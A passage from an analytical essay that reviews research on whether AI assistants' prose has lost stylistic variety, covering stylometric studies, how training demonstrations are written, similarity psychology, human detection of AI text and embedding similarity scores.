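In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used a similar design and reported the size of the shifts. They started with 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and kept the 8,290 for which all six of their models gave usable continuations. All four instruction-tuned models overused the same constructions. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o. Cohen's d is the average difference between the model's text and the matching human text, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

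| Construction | Example | Rate relative to humans | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she closed the door" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| Nominalisation | "development" for "develop" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "clear and simple" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised us" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |

These figures allow a rough check on the worked example. If we take each d as the size of the shift in units of ordinary variation between texts, the squares add up to about 4.7, against a spread of 4 (one unit for each construction), so the similarity would be about 0.54. The true figure could be higher, because differences between paired texts can vary more than single texts do. If the human and model texts varied equally and independently, it would be about 0.70.

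Either figure is well below 0.82, and a fuller list of features would probably lower it further, because these four constructions were among the best at distinguishing the models from people. But the researchers had told the models to imitate someone else's style, and their list left out layout. An assistant writing in its usual style, with headings and bold labels, may well differ more from ordinary prose.

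GPT-4o also uses some words conspicuously often. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and included "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. Readers would rarely encounter "tapestry" in a news report or podcast, so they could notice it after a handful of outputs.

### What "stylistic collapse" measures

Mahapatra's paper reports much larger effects. It claims that instruction-tuned models "systematically collapse language entropy", which sounds like a loss of variety. To test this, Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. The measure for each feature was

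amplification = average rate in the model's output / average rate in training text

This is a ratio of two averages, like the figures for GPT-6 Astra's em dashes. Despite the word "collapse", the comparison of 13 models measures a shift and does not measure spread. Mahapatra measured variety directly, but only in four small models trained for the study, none of which is an assistant.

The size of the shift is also doubtful. Mahapatra reports that headers appeared at an average of 16,853% of their usual rate across the 13 models, but nearly all of this comes from one model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, at 209,675%. Without it, the average would be about 785%.

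Even OLMo's figure depends mostly on the choice of training text. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with Dolma, the dataset they were trained on, and most of the other models with a different dataset, The Pile. Headers were about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the sample from The Pile. Measured against The Pile, the same OLMo output would have scored about 259%. The figures for "delve into" are also based on few occurrences, fewer than 20 in the roughly 30 million tokens sampled from The Pile.

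Another problem is that the ratio compares different kinds of writing. The models wrote essays in response to 15 prompts on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the training text contained documents of every kind. People asked to write the same essays would also use "in conclusion" more often than it appears in the average document.

In Mahapatra's theory of context shift, even a model that had learned its training text perfectly would sample from a narrow part of it when asked for an explanation. This resembles the argument about demonstrators, with kinds of document in place of writers. But if the theory is right, much of the amplification may reflect the prompts, and only a comparison with people answering the same prompts could show how much does not.

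Mahapatra also concludes that alignment training doesn't contribute to the shift, because none of four base models differed significantly from its instruction-tuned version (p > 0.25 for each pair). This is weak evidence for no effect, since average amplification more than doubled after tuning in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 features with such uneven ratios could easily miss a real change. Reinhart et al. and Milička et al. both compared models with matched human continuations and found that base models were generally closer to human style than tuned models. Their comparisons are much better controlled, so their conclusion is more likely to be right.

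### When researchers measure the spread as well

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at both a model's shift and its spread in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT-3.5's texts on the same topics. They counted 27 function words, such as "the" and "of", and reduced the counts to two dimensions. ChatGPT's texts were clearly shifted from the human ones on the first dimension. The table gives each group's interquartile range, the width of its middle half.

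| Texts | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Human Wikipedia entries | 1.55 | 1.19 |
| ChatGPT essays | 1.23 | 2.07 |
| ChatGPT Wikipedia entries | 1.29 | 1.62 |

ChatGPT's texts varied somewhat less than the human ones on the first dimension and more on the second. A model that faithfully reproduced a mixture of writers would show roughly this pattern, though Dentella and colleagues call it unexpected because many people wrote the human texts and a single model wrote the rest.

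In the same experiment, human essays differed sharply from human Wikipedia entries on the first dimension, but ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on that dimension. ChatGPT kept much of the variety within each kind of text but lost most of the difference between the two kinds. Part of that difference returned when the researchers used other prompts.

Newer models also differ in how much their writing varies. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) maps reviews that six models wrote in imitation of particular people. Each model's reviews form their own cluster, and the clusters for Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 are more compact than some others. The maps are only suggestive, because the mapping method does not reliably preserve the relative sizes of clusters.

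For *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven open instruction-tuned models write conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. In every case, the models' texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. That distance could reflect a shift in style, a change in how much the texts varied, or both, so the researchers also added up the variances of the 67 features they measured. The models tended to vary less than people in four of the five kinds of writing and more than people in conversation. In academic writing, two of the seven models were within the human range. The sampling settings can't explain the lost variety, because the researchers used a temperature of 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens.

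A smaller spread might still be hard for a reader to notice. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that, after post-training, the variance between stories in simple features such as comma rate and word length was 0.73 times the human variance. In the worked example, where the shared shift is large, cutting the variance by that much would raise the similarity of two texts from 0.82 to 0.86.

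## How much style do the writers of training examples share?

The writers of training examples share a style partly because developers want them to. A developer chooses who writes the example answers, tells them what a good answer looks like, and edits or throws out answers that don't fit. If the remaining answers differ little in style, an assistant that copied them faithfully would sound like one person. An assistant's uniform voice needs another explanation if the answers still differ a lot.

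### How developers commission demonstrations

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, screened for their ability to spot harmful text and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. It trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, an average of roughly 325 each. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and 14 were under 35, though they came from ten countries.

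OpenAI also published part of its instructions for judging answers. It told contractors to look for clear language and to treat rambling, or repeating information from the question, as a fault. In borderline cases, they had to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. People who judged answers by this standard probably followed it in their own writing too.

The screening test doesn't seem to have selected people with unusually similar tastes. When contractors ranked answers, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group who had not taken the test.

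*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) recruited far more widely, with over 13,500 volunteers. Its guidelines asked for assistant replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and mindful of safety, but told volunteers playing the user to be as diverse and challenging as they could. Volunteers also ranked one another's replies, and highly ranked replies earned their writers points on a public leaderboard, so people who wrote in an unpopular style earned fewer points.

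A few people's style can dominate a dataset with thousands of contributors. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the data. Suppose ten people wrote half of the answers and 10,000 people wrote the rest, with equal shares within each group. Two answers picked at random would come from the same person 2.5% of the time, the same rate as if 40 people had written all the answers in equal shares.

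In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further in shaping style, seeking 1,000 examples with varied prompts but answers "stylistically aligned with each other". They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, excluding any shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. In articles from the how-to site wikiHow, they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". They wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because a consistent format had improved the model in early tests.

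Habits that seem natural to AI assistants may come from choices like these, made by a small team that could have chosen differently. The rule against "I" and "my" excludes the kind of personal story that set Reddit users apart from the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study. LIMA's writers often began by acknowledging the question, while OpenAI's instructions discouraged repeating it.

Some of the shared style exists before anyone gives the writers instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that answers on Stack Exchange and wikiHow mostly suited a helpful assistant already, so a program could select them. Popular Reddit answers were often jokes, so the researchers had to pick suitable ones by hand. People who answer strangers' questions on a moderated site tend to adopt a similar style.

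### When a model writes or edits the demonstrations

Developers can also get uniform demonstrations by having another model write them. Kilcher and colleagues report that most open datasets of the time paired prompts with model-written answers.

Even a model that only rewrites human answers makes their style much more uniform. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite people's answers to 944 programming questions while keeping the meaning. The standard deviation of average sentence length fell from 100 words to 21, and that of layout features per sentence, such as headers and bullet points, fell from 1.36 to 0.28. The answers varied as much in predictability as before, partly because the researchers had removed rewrites whose predictability differed much from the original's.

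Developers who care only about performance may accept this loss, because training on more uniform text can produce better models. A model that Li, Hua and colleagues trained on GPT-3.5's own answers solved 31.0% of programming tasks at the first attempt, compared with 26.6% for one trained on the human answers, although GPT-4 had rated the two sets of answers as similar in quality. The researchers also built a tool that selects the most stylistically consistent examples in a dataset. In the best case, a model trained on the selected 0.7% of the data matched or beat one trained on all of it.

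These accounts date from 2022 to 2024, and the companies that make today's leading assistants publish much less about their demonstrations. Today's models write far better than GPT-3.5 did, so model-written demonstrations are probably more common now.

### How much human writers still differ

People write differently even when conveying the same facts. *Characterizing Variation in Crowd-Sourced Data for Training Neural Language Generators* (Juraska and Walker, 2018) analyzes nearly 50,000 short restaurant descriptions in the E2E dataset. Crowd workers wrote each description from a set of three to eight facts, such as the restaurant's name, price range and location. Each set of facts had more than eight descriptions on average. The table gives the share of training texts that contained each stylistic marker.

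| Marker | Example | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative pronoun | "a pub that serves fish" | 19.3% |
| Phrase moved to the front | "By the river, the Mill serves…" | 14.5% |
| Gerund | "serving English food" | 11.2% |
| "There" as subject | "There is a cheap café" | 10.0% |
| Contrast | "cheap but poorly rated" | 5.4% |
| Apposition | "the Mill, a riverside pub" | 4.6% |
| Modal verb | "you can find" | 4.1% |
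| Subordinating conjunction | "while keeping prices low" | 2.9% |
| Grouping word | "both cheap and friendly" | 1.8% |
| Imperative | "Don't bring the family" | 1.0% |

The shares add up to about 75%, so the average text contained fewer than one of these markers. Two texts chosen at random would differ on about 1.3 of the ten markers. The writers varied mostly in whether they used an uncommon construction at all. Juraska and Walker didn't break the figures down by writer, so some of this variation must be between texts by the same person.

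A model can lose even this modest variety. When Juraska and Walker trained a small network on the full dataset, it began every description with the restaurant's name. They then added labels to the training data showing which facts people had put before the name, and the network put the labelled facts first 98% of the time. So the network could learn the less common pattern, but it didn't use it without the labels. This may be because the researchers generated text by searching for a highly probable description instead of sampling one. Such a search favours the majority's choices, much as greedy decoding does.

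Longer answers leave more room for writers to differ. Li, Hua and colleagues compared human and GPT-3.5 answers to 407 prompts from LIMA and to the 944 programming questions. The table gives the standard deviation of each feature across answers.

| Feature | LIMA, human | LIMA, GPT-3.5 | Programming, human | Programming, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of function words (type-token ratio) | 20.5 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 8.1 |
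| Variety of function words (MTLD, less affected by length) | 4.4 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Average sentence length in words | 49.2 | 17.0 | 100.2 | 23.6 |
| Punctuation | 63.7 | 9.3 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Reading ease (Flesch score) | 28.0 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 16.9 |
| Layout features per sentence | 1.37 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 0.41 |

The human answers varied more in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but some of the gaps are probably exaggerated. The punctuation measure seems to count marks across the whole answer, and on the LIMA prompts it averaged 64.5 for people and 14.1 for GPT-3.5. Relative to those averages, the human spread was only about 1.5 times as large. In the programming set, the average human "sentence" had 124 words, which suggests the software counted blocks of code as sentences.

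Each prompt also had only one human answer, so the figures can't separate a writer's habits from the demands of the prompt or the customs of the website. Most of these writers weren't following shared instructions either. LIMA mixes how-to articles, forum answers and short stories, which would differ even if one person had written them all. But LIMA's human answers varied more than GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the difference. The human answers varied more even though Zhou and colleagues had selected and edited them for consistency.

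### New York Times writers and language models

One study seems to show directly that models have lost the differences between writers. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reused texts from a 2024 study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, in which six models wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times articles, given each article's headline and first three words. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran these and the journalists' originals through a computer grammar of English and counted how often each grammatical construction and type of word occurred. By this measure, journalists differed more from one another than from the models, and the models hardly differed from one another. The researchers describe the model as an "average" human author and call the effect a "flattening".

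But a faithful mixture of writers would produce the same pattern. If writers vary independently around their group's average with variance σw², the average squared distance is 2σw² between two writers and σw² between a writer and the group average. A large body of text from a faithful mixture is also close to the group average because it pools many writers' work. The table gives the expected squared distances, in units of σw², for models that each copy a different hundred writers in equal proportion and for models that always write like the average writer.

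| Pair | Faithful mixtures | Always the average writer |
|---|---|---|
| Two human writers | 2 | 2 |
| A human writer and a model | 1.01 | 1 |
| Two models | 0.02 | 0 |

The study couldn't have distinguished these two kinds of model. Zamaraeva and colleagues measured similarity by cosines, but this makes no difference, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals two minus twice their cosine.

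Zamaraeva and colleagues pooled each model's texts into a single list of frequencies and compared it with a separate list for each of the 12 journalists who had more than 100 sentences in the data. The pattern held when they used random samples of the models' sentences to balance the amounts of text. The sampling corrects for the unequal amounts but not for the pooling, because a random sample still mixes sentences from many articles and averages over whatever voices the model has. It also averages over subjects, whereas a journalist may write mostly about one.

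A fairer test would group each model's paragraphs by the journalist whose headlines they came from. If a model's 12 groups differed from one another much less than the 12 journalists did, that would be evidence of lost variety.

The study puts a limit on how far the models' average style had moved. If that average lay a distance |s| from the journalists' average, the squared distance between a journalist and a model would be about σw² + |s|². This can be less than 2σw² only if |s|² is smaller than σw², which also includes differences in subject and chance variation in small samples. Shared style can hide the differences between writers only in the opposite case, where the shift is much larger than those differences. However, these models date from 2023, the paper does not describe them as assistants, and they were imitating a newspaper.

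Comparing pooled text with pooled text shows more about the shift. In their use of sentence constructions, the models had cosine similarities of 0.995 to 0.997 with the New York Times as a whole, about the same as the Wall Street Journal's 0.995. In word forms, such as plurals and past tenses, five of the six models were even closer to the Times, at about 0.999. So the models shared a small departure from the Times's grammar, about as large as the difference between the two newspapers.

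### How distinct is one person's style?

Amazon reviews give a better idea of how much writers differ in a single text. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* used a program trained to recognise authors to measure the stylistic distance between reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. Each person's reviews were all in different product categories, so a shared subject can't explain why they were closer.

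Reviews by the same person differ only because a person's writing varies from text to text, while reviews by different people also reflect differences between writers. The gap between the two distances is 47% of the larger one, so stable differences between writers account for nearly half of the variation between reviews. This is close to the half assumed in the worked example of shared style. A human reader would probably notice a smaller share, because the program was trained to detect whatever distinguishes authors. Demonstrators may also differ less than these reviewers, who had no style guidelines to follow.

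The researchers then chose 100 people with especially consistent styles, showed six models three reviews by each person, and asked for a new review in that person's style. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the person's own reviews was less than 0.265, the cutoff that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.5%. But with each of two prompts, Gemini's reviews contained about 700 sentences copied word for word, while the people's own reviews had only 58 such matches with one another. The other five models each had an average distance of more than 0.371, so their imitations were typically less like the target's writing than another customer's review would be.

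Each model also kept its own style while imitating 100 different people. A classifier that attributed each review to one of the six models or to a person was right about 87% of the time. This suggests a shared shift in style that instructions do not easily remove, but it doesn't show that the models' outputs varied less than people's.

People also have favourite phrases, and they repeated them across their own reviews more than most of the models reused them. A model can therefore match a person's sentence length and tone but still miss much of what makes that person recognisable.

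### Which differences are small?

Writers differ least in the features that guidelines or filters control. For example, LIMA kept only Stack Exchange answers that avoid the first person and fall within a fixed range of lengths. Writers who follow guidelines like OpenAssistant's probably differ little in politeness and in how they open their answers, although none of these studies measured this for individual writers. Genre may determine other features, such as how often writers use plurals and past tenses in a news report.

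Sentence length, layout and favourite phrases seem to vary much more. The claim that demonstrators differ only slightly is therefore wrong for some features, and for those the shared-style explanation works only if readers miss the differences in a single text. They may well miss a preference for "both" or for relative clauses, but they can see layout at a glance.

LIMA's human answers averaged 0.43 layout features per sentence, with a standard deviation of 1.37. Since the measure can't fall below zero, a spread that large means most answers had little formatting and a few had a lot. A model that copied these writers would usually write plain paragraphs. An assistant that puts headings and bold labels in nearly every answer probably learned to do so from another source, such as stricter guidelines, model-written demonstrations or preference optimisation.

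## What do readers notice when they judge that texts sound alike?

Two answers can share a layout and a warm opening but differ in sentence length, vocabulary and humour. The shared-style explanation depends on readers giving more weight to the similarities than to the differences.

Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades, though mostly with things other than prose. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each thing as a set of features and proposed what he called the contrast model:

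S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of texts a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those found only in a, and B − A those found only in b. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights.

Suppose all three weights and the salience of every feature are 1. Two answers both address the reader as "you". The first also has a joke and long sentences, and the second has a quotation and a rhetorical question. The table shows what happens if both answers gain four habits (a restated question, bold labels, a warm tone and an offer of more help), or if they instead lose the features they don't share.

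| Pair of answers | Shared features | Only in the first | Only in the second | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Four shared habits added | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All differences removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity rises by the same amount whether the writers pick up common habits or lose their own, so someone who knew only how alike the answers seemed couldn't tell which had happened.

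This result depends on the weights. If θ were zero, the added habits would have no effect, just as a shared shift in style doesn't change the distance between two texts. If α and β were zero, only the shared habits would matter.

### How much does a shared feature count?

Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, asked students to rate the similarity of pairs from 1 to 20 to estimate how much shared and unshared features matter. Some pairs were short descriptions of people, such as a high-school teacher and a tax consultant. Adding a trait such as "naturalist" to both descriptions raised the rating by 6.50 points on average, while adding a trait to only one lowered it by 0.27. In simple drawings, unshared features mattered more than shared ones. Adding an object such as a cloud or a tree to both drawings raised the rating by 1.06, while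 adding one to a single drawing lowered it by 2.72. These averages come from 44 students who saw each pair all at once.

In the descriptions of people, a shared trait counted about 24 times as much as an unshared one. Shared habits probably have a smaller advantage in prose, and may have none, because prose holds together much better than those lists of unrelated traits. Ritov and colleagues found that shared features count for less when the parts of a thing hold together. They divided the effect of adding a feature to both things by the sum of that effect and the effect of adding it to one. The result was 0.82 when vertical lines separated the objects in a drawing and 0.73 when a horizontal line joined them into a scene. Adding structure to verbal descriptions also lowered it.

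When two things are very similar, people also tend to take their shared features for granted and look for the differences. This may be why someone can complain that all assistants sound the same and still have a favourite.

How noticeable a habit is also depends on the prose a reader is used to. Tversky lists informational content among the things that make a feature salient, and a habit carries more information if it is rare in that prose. He gives no formula for this, but one simple option is to measure salience in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of how often the habit occurs. A habit found in one ordinary text in twenty would have a salience of 4.3 bits, and one found in half of all texts would have 1 bit. For a reader who saw the first habit in 90% of texts, because most of them came from assistants, its salience would fall to 0.15 bits, and the shared style would be much harder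 to notice.

The contrast model can explain a judgment more easily than it can predict one. *Respects for Similarity* cites Murphy and Medin's argument that the model's weights change with the context and the task, so two things have no single degree of similarity. *On the similarity of features* objects that people already rely on similarity when they pick out features. For example, "Great question!" and "What a thoughtful thing to ask" count as a shared feature only for a reader who already finds them alike. The model therefore shows how a common style could dominate a reader's impression, but experiments with readers are needed to find out whether it does.

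### Do unfamiliar groups seem more uniform?

People tend to see groups they don't belong to as less varied than their own, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. In a 1980 experiment, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed Princeton and Rutgers students a video of a student making a simple choice, and asked how many others at that student's university would choose the same. The viewers generalised more readily from a student at the other university than from one at their own, mainly when they had no strong expectations about the choice.

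The effect is usually small, and it is stronger for real, lasting groups than for groups that researchers create in a laboratory. Guinote et al. (2002) describe it as "consistent, although not universal". Their two studies also suggested that members of powerful groups really do differ more from one another than members of less powerful groups do. In the first study, more and less powerful groups interacted and then judged each other. In the second, other people watched and rated the same groups, some without knowing which had more power.

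The effect may arise because people meet fewer members of other groups, and small samples usually look less varied than the group they come from. Suppose a stylistic habit follows a normal distribution and a reader estimates its variance from three texts. The usual estimate is right on average, but it is too low 63% of the time, because a few very high estimates balance many low ones. With 21 texts, it is too low 54% of the time. So a reader who judged variety this way from a few texts would often think an unfamiliar kind of writing was more uniform than it is.

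Research on faces also suggests that familiarity helps people tell individuals apart, though perhaps not by much. In 2001, Christian Meissner and John Brigham reviewed 39 articles on memory for faces, covering nearly 5,000 participants. People were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a previously seen face if it was of their own race, and about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race. But the amount of contact people had with the other race explained only about 2% of the variation in this bias.

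These findings concern people and faces, so applying them to prose is an inference. They would predict that people hear more variety in assistants' writing as they read more of it, which is doubtful because many of the people who complain about the uniform voice read a great deal of AI text. But these readers may be practicing a different skill. Someone who learns the faces of new colleagues has to tell them apart, while someone who reads AI text often only wants to know whether a person wrote it, and so learns what AI texts have in common.

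### Which cues do readers name?

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by people or models. For each human article, the researchers had a model write another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length.

Four of the readers used AI models rarely, or only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who often used the models for writing and editing, caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the human ones. A majority vote among these five misjudged only one of 180 articles across three experiments, which covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro.

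Every reader had to explain every decision. The table shows how often the experienced readers' explanations mentioned the most common types of cue.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words, such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not just this, it's this"; lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few errors and little variety |
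| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every quoted person speaks in the same formal way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

The most common cue is vocabulary that departs from ordinary prose, which a reader can see in a single article. Some other cues involve a lack of variety within one article, such as sentences of similar length or little difference between the people quoted. Readers can notice all of these cues without comparing one article with another.

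Only one of the five experienced readers picked up on names like Emily and Sarah, although Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. This is the best evidence here that shared departures from human writing stand out more than lost variety. Either name is unremarkable in a single article, whereas "testament" can look odd the first time a reader sees it. However, the readers judged articles one at a time, and they might have noticed the names if they had been asked to compare a whole set.

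Experience changes which signs people look for. Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models. Experienced readers knew which words the models overused, and most of what they knew carried over to other companies' models. Three who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles. A fourth, who relied more on vocabulary, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude experiment. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles.

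These results come from only five experienced readers, so they show what practised people can do but don't establish what most users notice. The researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the best performer in an early trial.

### Can feedback teach people what to notice?

Most people seem to start with the wrong idea of how AI writing sounds. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the human author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Each reader judged 17 pairs, trying to pick the human passage. Readers who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for readers who got no feedback until the end.

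Readers without feedback expected AI writing to sound formal and prepared, like an official document. They identified GPT-4o's passage more often when it matched this stereotype, and they made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. They also tended to assume a human wrote the more readable passage, although they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read about 70% of the time. Feedback weakened that assumption and greatly reduced the influence of the stereotype.

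Milička and colleagues measured how far apart the passages in each pair were across eight dimensions of style. They expected the pairs that were further apart to be easier to judge, but found no significant effect in either group. Readers therefore don't necessarily notice a stylistic difference that researchers can measure. They seem to respond to particular differences that they have learned to associate with AI, or wrongly expect from it.

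Using AI more often did not improve accuracy in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the results from Russell and colleagues. But the experienced readers in that study wrote and edited with AI models, so they had to examine the models' prose closely, while the Czech participants reported only how often they used the models. The Czech passages were also much shorter, and the researchers had removed the formatting. If people can barely recognise AI writing in 100 words of plain text, its familiar voice probably depends on layout, longer answers or habits that readers learn to notice over many answers.

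### How do people judge variety across many texts?

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who compare a model's outputs with one another as part of their work. The researchers often talked about the "diversity" of a set of outputs but had no agreed way to measure it. One called judging it an "impression test". Some needed a handful of outputs to form a judgment, while others needed hundreds. Another researcher had noticed stories with many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that made them similar.

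Reading a list of outputs isn't a very good way to judge how much they vary. Reif and colleagues showed 47 people pairs of output sets that a model had written from one prompt at slightly different temperatures. They asked which set was more diverse, counting the higher-temperature set as correct. Among the 36 people who finished both versions of the task, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with a diagram that merged repeated words and phrases than with a plain list. One participant said it was hard to remember something from 20 lines earlier. The list worked better for questions about details, such as which name appeared most often in a set of 20 outputs.

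People are much better at noticing differences in meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different from each other as possible, and then to rephrase one of them five times. Other workers rated how diverse each set was and, in a separate test, rated sets that models had written at different temperatures. The table shows how closely the intended differences correlated with these ratings and with the proportion of distinct words and phrases, which a program calculated. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

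| What varied between sets | Judge | Story endings | Replies to comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | People | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Meaning | Program | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Temperature | People | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | Program | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The program was better at detecting changes in temperature, which mostly affected the wording of these older models' responses, while people were better at seeing that five differently worded responses made the same point. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that meaning contributed more than form to how similar people rated answers to one prompt. Readers may therefore say that five versions of one idea sound the same even if the wording varies a lot.

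Tevet and Berant concluded that people also find it hard to judge wording separately from meaning. When they asked workers to rate only the variety of form in the human-written sets, the ratings still correlated with whether the meanings varied, at 0.35 to 0.56. Some of the wording may really have varied more in the sets whose meanings varied.

Judgments of variety can also depend on how good the texts are. In a pilot study with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses. In the main study, they had workers first rate the quality of one response, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. If ordinary readers make the same mistake, someone who finds an assistant's prose bland may also underestimate how much it varies. Tevet and Berant also found that sets of more than ten responses were hard to judge.

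*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, a later study by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), cites the same problem but avoids it by using a model as the judge. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the variety of sets of sentences about everyday situations, and its judgments matched those of trained annotators 80.6% of the time. But when they asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it showed a bias toward the second, choosing it 87% of the time even after they had shuffled the order. They therefore had it score each set instead.

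Programs that count distinct phrases have the opposite weakness to people, because they can give high scores to nonsense. The human-labelled examples also need careful interpretation. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) points out that in one difficult subset of Tevet and Berant's data, the low-variety sets often rephrase a dramatic ending. A program that measures how surprising the text is could therefore score those sets too highly.

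### A number that missed the feeling

Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, describes AlgorithmWatch's attempt to measure the feeling of sameness. He asked models from OpenAI, xAI and Google for lists of 200 dates in world history, because a program can match dates even when the descriptions differ. He collected about 300 lists containing more than 70,000 events. A ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14 events in common out of 100, close to the average of 18 for two ChatGPT lists.

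Kayser-Bril was struck by what the lists left out, even though those numbers suggest a lot of variety. The fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times and the destruction of Hiroshima was in almost every list, but none included the fall of Angkor or the destruction of Benin City in 1897. He compared measuring the similarity of such lists to using a colour meter "calibrated solely on shades of gray".

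His reaction shows a shared departure outweighing the differences, although it concerns content and comes from one reader. The lists differed in most of their events, but he compared them with a wider idea of history, and they all fell short of it. The overlap between two lists doesn't measure that shortfall. He also had no lists from people given the same request, who might have left out Angkor too.

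The experiments with readers have a similar gap, because none asked people to rate how uniform a set of human texts and a set of model texts sounded when both answered the same prompts under the same instructions. Russell and colleagues matched the articles by title, but their readers judged each article separately. Tevet and Berant used human-written sets in one test and model-written sets in another, and Reif and colleagues compared only models' outputs. There is good evidence that readers notice conspicuous habits in single texts, but the claim that those habits outweigh real variety across a whole set still needs a direct test.

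## Do high similarity scores show that models have lost variety?

The best-known evidence that models have lost variety comes from measuring the similarity of their answers to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto, a life goal or a birthday message. In the experiment that The Hechinger Report described, they collected 50 answers to each prompt from more than 70 models. A program then scored how similar the answers were, with a maximum score of 1.

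The main results cover 25 of the largest or strongest models. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a web page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

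These scores look high, but nobody can interpret them without knowing what they measure and what a normally varied set of answers would score.

### What the scores measure

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train it to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

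cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. This is the same cosine as in the worked example of a shared shift in style, but here it compares embeddings, which mostly reflect subject matter.

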